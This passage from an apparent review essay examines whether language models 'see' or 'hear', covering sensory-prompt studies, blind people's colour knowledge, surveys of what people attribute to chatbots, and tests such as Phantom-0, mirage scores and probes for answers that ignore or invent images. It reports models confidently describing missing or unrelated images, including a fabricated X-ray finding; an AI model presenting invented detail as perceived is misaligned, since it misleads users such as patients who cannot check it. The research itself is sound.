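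That is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and other results are evidence against images being the cause. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the earlier models' average by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants. If images were responsible, colour should have improved more than pitch. GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, but before Wu and colleagues retrained it, its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. Xu and colleagues themselves mention that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text, performed about as well as GPT-4.

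A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice, with and without images, and change nothing else. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains that if the two versions had the same representations, there would be little reason to think that sensory training matters for the question under study. If they differed, data from people could show which was the better model of the human mind. Comparing commercial models can't settle whether sensory training matters, because they differ in size, data and training method.

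### Asking a text-only model to "see" or "hear"

The studies so far treat a model's knowledge of the senses as fixed. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tried to change it with a word in the prompt. In this test, they gave the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images to Qwen3 models trained only on text. One version of the prompt asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, another asked it to imagine hearing it, and a third did neither. The model wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its internal activity over that text. They gave the images themselves to DINOv2, a vision encoder trained only on images. For sound, they used 975 captioned recordings and the audio encoder BEATs.

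They measured the match by comparing nearest neighbours:

$$\text{Align} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ captions that the language model represents as most similar to caption $i$, and $N'_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ images that the encoder represents as most similar to image $i$. If $k$ is 10 and three of the neighbours match, the caption scores 0.3.

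In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, putting "see" in the prompt moved the representations closer to the vision encoder's and further from the audio encoder's, while "hear" did the reverse. One caption described *nasi goreng Pattaya*, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without a sensory word, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours among the representations included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With "see", the model wrote about rice, egg and toppings, and the caption's neighbours were a filled pancake and a plate of spaghetti.

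The effect depended on the text the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues measured the model before it had written anything, the sensory words made the match worse. Rewriting the finished texts without sensory words also reduced the match. Adding ten random visual words to the captions reduced it too, so the words have to suit the scene.

A plainer description than "perceive" is that the instruction leads the model to write about what things look like, these words become part of its input, and its internal activity then reflects them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the visual evidence is "never actually supplied". Only DINOv2 received the picture, and the language model's only connection to it is the caption. The model is doing something similar to a friend on the phone who hears the name of the dish and pictures an omelette without knowing what is on the plate.

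The measure also does not require the details to be true. The model mentioned shrimp and chicken as possible toppings, which would bring the text closer to other text about food whether or not the photograph showed either. Wang and colleagues warn that sensory prompts may encourage invented details, and sometimes these are far-fetched. For the caption "MOLA map of Suess", which describes a map of part of Mars, the "see" prompt led the model to mention Narnia and Dr. Seuss.

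Asking a language model to imagine seeing a scene has a small practical benefit. Wang and colleagues had one model write captions for a set of images and another, without access to the images, answer 2,334 yes-or-no questions from the captions. This instruction raised the second model's accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%. It helped the model use the captions better, which is useful if the captions are accurate.

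### What people born blind know about colour

People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour without seeing it. *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, reports that they can tell that red is closer to orange than to green and know that colours form a circle. Many also share associations such as red with heat and blue with cold. In 2025, *Learning about color from language* showed that ordinary word embeddings contain these associations and predict the answers of both blind and sighted English speakers. Embeddings based on fiction predicted the answers best, better even than GPT-4.

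Language conveys some things better than others. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who became blind early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which blind people's knowledge of how animals look mostly agreed with sighted people's but differed on colour.

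The comparison shows that nobody needs sight to learn how colours relate, but not that a learner can do without senses altogether. A blind woman who learns that red is a hot colour has felt heat, and she can ask people questions. She also needs far less language than a large model. Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person takes in 30 to 400 million words by the age of 20, between a thousand and a hundred thousand times fewer than developers use to train such a model. The colourblind adults in the metaphor study are an even looser comparison, because they can see and most confuse only some colours.

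*Consensus Paper* uses the example of a blind person trying to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. If she knows the colour circle, she can work out which colours would match, but she has to ask someone or use a device to find out the colour of the shirt in her hand. A model without an image of the shirt also has to be told its colour.

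## Why readers take a model's words as reports of perception

A chatbot can write that the navy shirt would go well with grey trousers without having received a photo or description of any shirt. The sentence reads like advice from someone who has looked in the wardrobe. When a friend gives such advice, the reader is nearly always right to assume that the friend has seen the shirt, which makes the assumption hard to drop when the advice comes from a chatbot.

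### From a description to a perception

Written out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who describe a scene in detail have usually perceived it, or heard about it from someone who did.
2. The model describes the scene in detail.
3. So the model perceived the scene.

The conclusion is slightly too strong even for people, since a friend may only have heard about the scene. The larger problem is the first premise, which holds for people because making up a scene takes effort, the details have to fit together, and the person may have to answer for them later. Novelists make that effort, but readers know from the cover that the book is fiction.

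A language model learned to write from the accounts of people who witnessed scenes other than the one it is describing. When a woman repeats her sister's account of a burst pipe, the details come from that pipe through her sister. A model that describes a burst pipe without a photo draws on descriptions of many pipes in its training text, and the one in the reader's kitchen may not be among them. A model can also add detail easily, because it produces "a slightly displaced fracture of the sixth rib" by the same process as "a fracture".

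The second premise is ambiguous. "Describes the scene" can mean that the model wrote a detailed description, which anyone can confirm by reading it. It can also mean that the description fits the scene, which readers can confirm only by looking at the scene. A user who has the photo can compare it with the description, but a patient who doesn't know how to interpret an X-ray can't check the description against it.

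Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a model's invented statements are not malfunctions, because the model samples true and false sentences from the same probability distribution. They point out that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while a chatbot returns one fluent answer, and they use the word "Epistemia" for the condition where plausible wording replaces evaluation. Their argument is a good reason not to infer from a model's fluency that it has access to what it describes, but a weaker reason to distrust every description, because a photo in the input changes the distribution and can make the correct description much more likely.

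How much a description reveals about access depends on how often the source would have written one without it. Let $A$ mean that the source had access to the photo and $D$ that it gave a detailed description. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of access after reading the description:

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(\neg A\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

Suppose a reader starts out 90% sure that the photo arrived, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that any source with the photo would describe it in detail 95% of the time. A person without the photo might still describe it 1% of the time. A detailed description from a person therefore multiplies the odds by 95, and the reader can be 99.9% sure that the person had the photo. If the source is a model that describes missing photos 60% of the time, close to the average that Asadi and colleagues measured, the odds rise by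 a factor of only 1.6, and the reader can be 93% sure. If the model described missing photos 6% of the time, about Claude Mythos Preview's rate of invention when part of a prompt was missing, the reader could be 99% sure.

The first premise can therefore be badly wrong for one model and mostly right for another, and the reader can't tell from the prose which kind of model wrote it.

### Idiom, role and factual claim

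A language model can use words for sensing as an idiom, as part of a role, or to make a factual claim that it perceived something. One way to tell these apart is to imagine the user objecting that the words aren't literally true. The objection would miss the point of an idiom and disrupt a role-play, but it would be relevant to a factual claim.

"That sounds painful" is an idiom when it answers a typed message about a stubbed toe. "Sounds" here means "seems, from what you tell me", as it does when people write it in letters. The only claim is that a stubbed toe hurts, which the message supports. In a voice call, a similar sentence can be a much stronger claim. "You sound as if you're in pain" is about the caller's voice, and the models that Li and colleagues tested did no better than chance at judging pain from the voice alone.

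"I've been waiting" could be a figure of speech, a line of fiction or a factual claim. "I've been waiting for someone to ask that" only means that the question is welcome. A companion app may use the sentence for a character who looks forward to the user's return, and the user can enjoy it as fiction. As a factual claim about an ordinary chatbot, it is false, because the model computes nothing between messages. It would be closer to the truth for a system that runs the model every few minutes to check whether a file has arrived.

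People readily accept such roles. In *Wild Narratives* (2024), participants talked with chatbots that played animals. One, playing a horse, described growing up on a farm and feeling nervous when a person first saddled and rode him. All the participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, yet some found the horse's life experiences authentic. People also call novels authentic, so these participants may not have believed that anything had felt the saddle.

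"I can see the crack in your photo" is harder to treat as an idiom or a role. Here "see" has a visible object, unlike in the common use of "I see" to mean "I understand". The sentence implies that the photo shows a crack, that the model received the photo, and that the model mentions the crack because of the photo. The user can check the first claim by looking at the photo. The software's records can show whether the model received it, but testing the third claim takes an experiment. A reader can accept all three without deciding whether the model experiences anything.

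Rewording the sentence does not remove these claims. "Your photo shows a crack" contains no "I" and no verb of sensing, but it still implies that its source had the photo. GPT-5's report on a nonexistent chest X-ray used the word "detected" without mentioning who did the detecting, so a rule against "I can see" would not have changed that line.

### What people say language models can do

Surveys give some idea of what people believe when they stop to think about it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, asked 470 US adults without a background in computing to rate how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). About a quarter went straight to the survey. The others first watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The researchers sorted the capacities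 into three groups by which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

| Capacities | All participants | After the companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 4.60 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 1.75 | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video called language models "social and intelligent beings" and compared talking to one with talking to a close friend. Its narrator also said that a model "listens". Its viewers rated language models' cognitive and emotional capacities higher than everyone else did. The overall effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard.

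These averages don't isolate what people think about seeing and hearing. Most of the survey's items came from a 2017 study by Weisman, Dweck and Markman, who asked about the capacities of people, animals, robots and objects and sorted those capacities into body, heart and mind. Their "mind" group combines perception with abilities such as remembering. A language model could get a high average in that group because people think it remembers things, even if they think it can't see.

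*Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kim and colleagues on the same 470 people, is more useful here because it plots every item. It uses the body, heart and mind groups. Among people who watched no video, the 13 "mind" items averaged 4.58. Judging by the order of the chart, detecting sounds ranked seventh of these, recognising someone tenth, perceiving depth eleventh and seeing things twelfth, ahead only of imagining.

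Seeing may have ranked low because many participants thought a language model can't see, or because they understood the question in different ways. ChatGPT already accepted photos when the survey took place in November 2024. One participant might have answered 6 because ChatGPT can read a menu from a photo, and another might have answered 1 because it has no eyes, even if they agreed on all the facts.

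Questions about other senses could have helped to separate these readings, but Chen and colleagues dropped them after a pilot with eight people. They removed six items on sensing and feeling, including "sensing temperatures" and "detecting odors", because the list seemed to have too many of that kind. Ordinary chatbots accept pictures and sound but not smells, so if people had rated hearing high and smell low, they would probably have been thinking about what a system can take in. Equally low ratings for both would have suggested that they were thinking about bodies or experience.

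The follow-up study by Chen and colleagues, with 604 new participants in August 2025, found the same effect of the companion video. It covered only ten capacities, such as having intentions and knowing things, none of which was a sense. Cognitive ratings fell from 5.58 in the first study to 5.22 on the items both studies used, while emotional ratings hardly changed. The researchers suggest that more contact with chatbots may have lowered people's opinion of the chatbots' intelligence.

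Other surveys combine perception with experience in different ways. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), who supplied six of the 40 items, studied attributions to ChatGPT alone and found that two dimensions, experience and intelligence, were enough to describe the answers. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, most of their US participants attributed at least some conscious experience to language models, and people who knew the systems better attributed more. This is compatible with the low emotional ratings in the table, because the average can be 1.75 if most people choose 2 and the rest choose 1.

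*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, comes closer to a question about the senses. It lists "perception and awareness" as a capacity separate from subjective experience and defines it as being "capable of perceiving and being aware of the world". But its detailed definition of subjective experience also includes perceiving, with visual and auditory experiences as examples, so a respondent who thinks a model processes photos without experiencing anything has no obvious answer to give.

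The effect of the companion video may not extend to milder messages. Stone (2025) surveyed 529 people for *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* and varied whether a news story described language models in human terms or as computation. The framing made no difference. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but for experience they rated it below infants and animals, though not below robots. A news story with human-sounding metaphors may have less effect than a video that tells viewers a model understands them.

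### Whether readers assume what they deny

A reader who says, when asked, that a chatbot can't see might still treat "I can see the crack in your photo" as an eyewitness report. If this is common, surveys will underestimate how often people attribute perception to models.

The best-known story about such behaviour dates from the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn a user's typed sentences into questions. His secretary had watched him build it but, according to the retelling in *The Language Trap*, still asked him to leave the room so that she could speak with ELIZA privately. People now call the tendency to read understanding into a program's words "the ELIZA effect".

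The secretary knew what the program was, so the story fits the hypothesis. It is weak evidence, though, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking that the diary is listening. In a later case, a Google engineer declared in 2022 that the company's LaMDA system was sentient. This case doesn't fit at all, because he openly asserted what people would deny under the hypothesis.

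Research on other mental states gives better support. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found that users attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems even while acknowledging that the systems lack them. The tendency was strongest when a system used language and responded to what the user did, as chatbots do. But attributing beliefs or intentions to a system is different from attributing sight or hearing to it, and people often say "it thinks" or "it wants" loosely, even about a thermostat.

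There is also evidence that an automatic response can be less generous to the machine than a considered answer. *LLM mind rep*, a set of slides from a psychology site at Princeton, describes a 2023 brain-imaging result in which regions involved in thinking about other minds responded differently to chatbot text and human text, even though the participants couldn't tell the two apart.

The second study by Chen and colleagues measured behaviour as well as stated beliefs. Participants read prepared answers from a fictional language model called Theta, then answered eight factual questions, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. The companion video raised people's ratings of mental capacities but did not reliably change how often they adopted Theta's answer, which they did about 75% of the time in every group. People's stated beliefs about a model's mind can therefore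 change without a matching change in how often they accept its answers.

Whether Theta contradicted itself did affect them. They adopted 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its inconsistent ones. Whether Theta was right made no reliable difference, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer. If readers treat descriptions of photos the same way, they will miss most invented ones. A made-up fracture report, for example, may contain no contradictions, and a reader without the X-ray has little else to judge it by.

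The hypothesis is only a plausible guess for now, because experiments that test it directly for sight or hearing are hard to find. An experiment could ask people whether a chatbot can see photos and later show them its description of a photo that had visibly failed to upload. The hypothesis would gain support if people who answered no relied on the description as often as people who answered yes.

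The opening question would need careful wording, because "see" can mean having visual experience or just receiving a photo and using it. Someone can consistently believe that a chatbot does the second but not the first, yet she would look inconsistent in a survey that used "see" for both. If the upload had failed, she would be wrong about whether the chatbot received the file, not about whether it has visual experience.

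### What the wording contributes

Studies of chatbot language have looked more at the word "I" than at words for sensing. *Mirages* (2023), whose title refers to the human qualities people read into dialogue systems, notes that readers can take first-person pronouns as signs of consciousness. Some systems write "I" because developers scripted it, and others because their training text uses it. *Chatbots language design* (2021) found that first-person pronouns can make a chatbot seem more human, though its participants preferred "we" to "I".

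The word "we" can also imply that a chatbot has a physical location. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) includes the output "well at least we're outside!" and classifies it as an expression of a relationship, because "we" groups the system with the user. The sentence also implies that the system knows where the user is and is there too. A reader who notices only the friendly tone may accept this without thinking about it.

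Outright claims to have a body seem to be less common. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted GPT-4o's human-like behaviours in conversations where Gemini 2.5 Pro played users with different personas. Relationship building was the most frequent of the four categories and physical embodiment the least frequent, whichever persona the user had. GPT-4o is an old model, but if newer ones are similar, readers see far more plain descriptions than claims to have eyes or ears, and their impression that a model has looked at something would come mostly from the descriptions.

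*AI models as consciousness attributors* reports that emotional language and self-reflection contributed most to how conscious readers thought a language model was, and both appear to matter more than displays of knowledge. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes a similar result, possibly from the same study, and adds a third feature, references to the model's own past, which might include "I've been waiting". It gives "I might be wrong" as an example of self-reflection. That would be awkward for developers, because a phrase that helps readers doubt an answer might also make the model seem more conscious.

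But the same feature raised some readers' attributions and lowered others', perhaps because a chatbot that talks about its feelings seems sincere to some readers and fake to others. The average effect of "I can see" could therefore be close to zero even if the phrase influenced nearly everyone.

None of these results isolates the effect of the phrase "I can see". To test it, researchers could give readers the same facts as "I can see a crack", "Your photo shows a crack" and "There is a crack", and ask each time whether the model had received the photo and whether it had experienced anything. The first wording might make readers more likely to believe that the model experienced something without changing whether they believe it received the photo, since all three imply that the photo arrived.

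### When "I can see" is useful shorthand

The strongest defence of perceptual wording is that it is often accurate in the sense that matters to the user. If a user's photo went through the vision encoder and the description depended on it, "I can see a crack" is a short and accurate way to say so. Drivers say that a car's camera didn't see a cyclist, and listeners don't take this to mean that the camera has experiences. Perceptual wording is also useful when a model can't do what was asked, since a user who reads "I can't see an attachment" knows at once that the upload failed.

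*Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives a more general version of the defence. People can predict what an assistant like ChatGPT will write by treating it as a helpful and honest person with beliefs and goals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that such predictions work for people because beliefs and desires really exist in their brains, and one could try the same argument for language models. *Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* addresses the more modest question of when it is reasonable for people to include capacities like understanding in their mental model of a language model.

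The same question can be asked about seeing. Someone who says that a friend can see a photo expects her to answer questions about it, to say something different about a different photo, and to say so if there is no photo. A model may do the first two but not the third. "It can see the photo" is then good shorthand when the photo is there, but it is misleading when the photo is missing, which is when the user most needs a warning. This is also a difficulty for Fodor's argument, because a prediction that fails when the photo is missing is poor evidence that the model sees as a person does.

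Readers who learn that a description isn't proof of perception can overcorrect and dismiss descriptions that may be accurate. Suppose a tenant sends a chatbot a photo of her ceiling, and it replies that a crack runs from the light fitting to the outer wall and that the plaster beside it is sagging. Her flatmate tells her to ignore this because chatbots can't see and only predict words. He is right not to infer perception from the description alone, but the photo was in the chatbot's input, so the description may still be accurate. They can both check it against the ceiling.

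Learning how models work can make people more careful about answers that give them a visible reason for doubt, without leading to such blanket dismissal. In the study with Theta, people who had watched the video about machines adopted Theta's self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. They adopted its consistent answers 87% of the time, about as often as everyone else.

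In tests by Su and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was far better at tracing lines than at counting. If those results carry over to photos of plaster, the tenant can trust the model's description of a crack's path across the ceiling more than its count of 14 cracks.

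## Testing whether a model's description depends on what it was given

Even if the chatbot's description matches the tenant's ceiling perfectly, that doesn't prove the description came from her photo. If many ceiling cracks start at a light fitting, a model could have got that detail right from her question alone. To test whether the description depended on the photo, someone has to change the model's input and run it again, or measure what happens inside the model.

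### Four tests

The simplest test, input ablation, is to remove the photo and repeat the question. If the model still describes a crack from the light fitting to the outer wall, the question was enough to produce that description. The photo may still have influenced the original answer, since the question and the photo can both make the same answer likely. If the description disappears, the presence of a photo mattered, but its contents may not have, because the model may only have detected that there was no attachment.

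In a substitution test, the tester replaces the photo with another image, such as a black rectangle, a dog or a different ceiling. If the model still describes the same crack, the description probably did not come from the photo. If it describes the new ceiling correctly, the description depends on what the image shows. A changed description is weaker evidence than a correct one, because it may fit neither ceiling. A different ceiling is a harder test than a dog, because a model can recognise that a dog is the wrong subject without examining the image in detail.

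In a conflict test, the tester keeps the photo but words the question to contradict it, for example by asking how large the damp patch is when the ceiling is dry. If the model replies that there is no damp patch, the photo influenced the answer more than the wording did, and if it gives a size, the reverse is true. The weaker influence may still have shifted the probabilities, as the word "banana" did in Xie and Alanwar's test with the purple banana.

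Probing doesn't change the input or the output. Probes have recovered a word's letters from a model's internal activity, and a researcher could use one in the same way to look for information about a crack in the photo. Again, success would not prove that the model's answer depends on that information. If the probe fails, the information may be missing or in a form the probe can't read.

Any test that compares outputs also has to allow for chance, because a model samples its tokens and can answer the same input differently. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without supplying any image. Its answers to the same prompt ranged from a normal result to diseases that need urgent treatment. Someone who ran the model once with an image and once without could mistake such variation for an effect of the image.

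### Asking about images that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues measured mirages with a test called Phantom-0, which has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates and paintings. They sent each question without an image. They added no instructions, except for "Answer based on the image" on a few questions that also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon.

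GPT-5 then judged every response, including its own. A response counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate, the percentage of such responses, averaged more than 60%. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models had rates of 90 to 100%.

Some answers were oddly exact. Gemini 3 Pro gave a count of 98 people in a crowd that did not exist. It also identified a newspaper's language as Spanish and quoted the headlines, but with less reasoning it identified the language as Chinese.

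Phantom-0 tests whether a model reports that an image is missing. A model could fail every time and still base its answers closely on the images it receives, so the test doesn't measure how much a model's ordinary answers depend on images.

### The mirage score

To measure that, Asadi and colleagues took six existing benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers, and ran four models on them with and without the images. They define the mirage score as

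$$M = \frac{A_0}{A_1}$$

where $A_0$ is accuracy without images and $A_1$ is accuracy with them. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models scored 70 to 80%. The averages for single benchmarks ran from 60 to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

One of the benchmarks, MicroVQA, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 43.8 / 61.5 ≈ 0.71.

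This figure ignores lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is then $A = k + (1-k)c$, which gives $k = (A-c)/(1-c)$. The share of its knowledge that survives without the images is

$$\frac{k_0}{k_1} = \frac{A_0 - c}{A_1 - c}$$

*MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) gives the accuracy of random guessing as 22.0%. With that value for $c$, GPT-5.1's corrected score is about 0.55, so it needed the image for a little under half of the questions it could answer by more than luck. If every question had five options, $c$ would be 20% and the corrected score would be 23.8 / 41.5 ≈ 0.57, but some questions evidently have fewer.

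The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions, which make up all of VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark in the study. If a model gets 80% right with the images and 50% right by guessing at random without them, its mirage score would be 50 / 80 ≈ 0.63 and its corrected score would be zero, because the text didn't help it.

Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA don't fit this claim. It answered 32.1% of the questions correctly without images (335 questions) and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. The counts may come from a separate run. Gemini 3 Pro's mirage score from these counts is 0.47, or 0.22 after the correction for chance, so it depended on images much more than GPT-5.1 did on this benchmark.

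### How a model can be right without the image

Even a carefully made benchmark can yield a high score without its images. Twelve biologists wrote the questions for MicroVQA, and Burgess and colleagues took care to make the images necessary. But when they first had a language model convert the questions to multiple choice, GPT-4o scored 85.1% with the images and 82.7% without, which would be a mirage score of 0.97. The correct option was typically about twice as long as the wrong ones, and many wrong options were implausible to anyone who knew some biology.

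They therefore built a program that asked a model to answer each question without its image and explain how it did so. The program then rewrote the question to block that strategy and tried again. In one case, the phrase "eye-ball shaped" had pointed to ice on the sample, so the program changed it to "spherical" and added other plausible causes. A question passed when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both got it wrong without the image. If no rewrite passed, the earlier version stayed in the benchmark.

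Without images, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% on the rewritten questions. That is not far below the 50.3% that biologists scored with the images, three minutes per question and internet access. Much of biology is regular enough that someone who knows the field can often guess what an image shows without seeing it.

The program also told the models that they would not get the image and should answer as well as they could. Asadi and colleagues suspected that such a warning changes the result. They gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without the images, and in one version added that the image had been removed and that the model should take its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the warning on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions in 30 subjects, accuracy was lower with the warning in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

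They infer that when the model treats its answer as a guess, it relies on obvious clues in the question, and that when it answers as if it had an image, it also draws on hidden patterns in how the benchmark's questions were made. This would fit their finding that Gemini 3 Pro, when given no images, scored higher if the instructions named the benchmark.

The evidence for two separate modes is weak, though. Models given the warning were also asked to write a reason, and the word "guess" may lead a model to reason less. Either way, a benchmark maker who warns the model will miss some of the questions the model can answer without the image.

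To test how well a model could do using only hidden patterns, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it further on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new test questions, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that referred to features of X-rays it had never received.

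Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test in its original training. Its result shows that a high score on ReXVQA is possible without images. It doesn't show that the model has more knowledge about chests than radiologists do, because the model was also trained on 100,000 questions in the same style, and no radiologist was. The result also doesn't show whether the leading models got their scores in the same way, since they had not had this special training.

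### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on existing benchmarks. It runs every model without images, discards each question that any of them got right, and then tests them all on the remaining questions with the images included. With three models, it removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM (which has expert-level medical questions), and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro.

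The mirage scores in this table follow from the published counts, without a correction for chance.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 41.1% |
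| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 72.8% |

If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would discard about half of a flawless benchmark. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that three quarters of the questions give away their answers.

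The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because B-Clean keeps only the questions that every model answered wrongly without the image. A model that always gave its text-only answer would score zero on them, compared with roughly 20% for random guessing. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on what remained of MicroVQA. The remaining questions may also be harder even for a model that uses the image well, because their images will tend to show unusual cases.

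Asadi and colleagues accept that scores after cleaning can only be used to compare the models that took part. They point out that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. The final gaps between them were about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro, and differences that small could easily be luck. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning.

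The MMMU-Pro results are good evidence that the models do use images. With the images, they correctly answered 67 to 73% of the questions that none of them had got right without images, far more than luck would explain. This is consistent with the researchers' claim, which is that you often can't tell from a benchmark score whether a model used the image to answer, not that models never use images.

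### Giving the model the wrong image

Newer models still often answer when the image doesn't suit the question. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, which are newer than any in the Phantom-0 test. They paired each question from ten benchmarks with four images: its own, another from the same benchmark, one from a different benchmark, and a black rectangle.

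They report mirages as a percentage of all inputs. A quarter of the inputs had the right image, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Multiplying the reported rate by 4/3 gives the percentage of unsuitable images for which a model gave an answer. The table shows these converted figures, first for an ordinary prompt and then for one with an added instruction to label the image as related, unrelated or blank.

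| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asked for a label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 100% | 79% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. With the ordinary prompt, a judge checked the answer for uncertainty, while with the other prompt, an unsuitable image counted as a mirage if the model labelled it "related". Even so, the three newer models could evidently recognise most unsuitable images when asked, but rarely mentioned the problem unprompted. Similarly, the leading voice systems in Mangla's study identified a medical monitor but ignored it in the call.

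A model's answer can change when the image changes and still have no support in the new image. For example, GPT-5.4 was asked what lay close to the front wall of the abdomen in a scan. It described free air when given the right scan, but answered "the liver" when given an unrelated image that did not support that answer.

The figures for the ordinary prompt are probably too high, because the judge read only the response. If a model received a photo of a street instead of a scan and described the street, the judge would count this as a mirage unless the model expressed doubt. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports mirage rates of 70 to 98% for its untrained models from a judge that read only the responses, and 45 to 88% from a judge that also received a caption of the image shown to the model.

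Miah and colleagues also built a detector that can run before the model answers. It uses CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, to compare the question with each patch of the image at successive layers. If the image suits the question, some patches should match the question better in the later layers. The detector accepted 10% of unsuitable images and correctly classified 83.5% of all inputs as related, unrelated or blank. But on the chest X-rays in ReXVQA, its score distinguished the right X-ray from another person's no better than chance.

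Such a detector could have stopped the model from inventing the rib fracture when it had no image. But it can't show whether an answer depends on the image, because it checks only whether the image and the question match.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model's internal activity can contain the information that an image is unsuitable even when its answer doesn't mention it. Miah and colleagues trained a probe on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, at the end of the prompt. Given one question with its own image and one with an unrelated image, the probe ranked the two correctly about 90% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, the model answered questions about unsuitable images without expressing doubt 98% of the time.

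*Mirage Probes* addresses the harder problem of whether an answer relied on an image that the model did receive. Nobody can tell this from the answer alone, so the study used the model's response with the image removed as a proxy. It labelled the original answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said that it couldn't answer or needed to see the image.

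To keep the probes from learning which topics go with which label, the researchers had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another to a non-mirage-like one. They trained probes on these pairs, which had the same image and nearly the same question.

Simple probes of the internal activity of two open models, with 2 and 32 billion parameters, identified the label with 57 to 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that read only the text of the answers reached 45 to 67%. The probes did better on every benchmark, by 1 to 13 points, so in some cases the internal activity added little to what could be predicted from the text alone.

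Another kind of probe used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, and it reached 71 to 97%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels also come from comparing the model's answers with and without the image. If the two answers are nearly identical, the model's activity is likely to be similar too.

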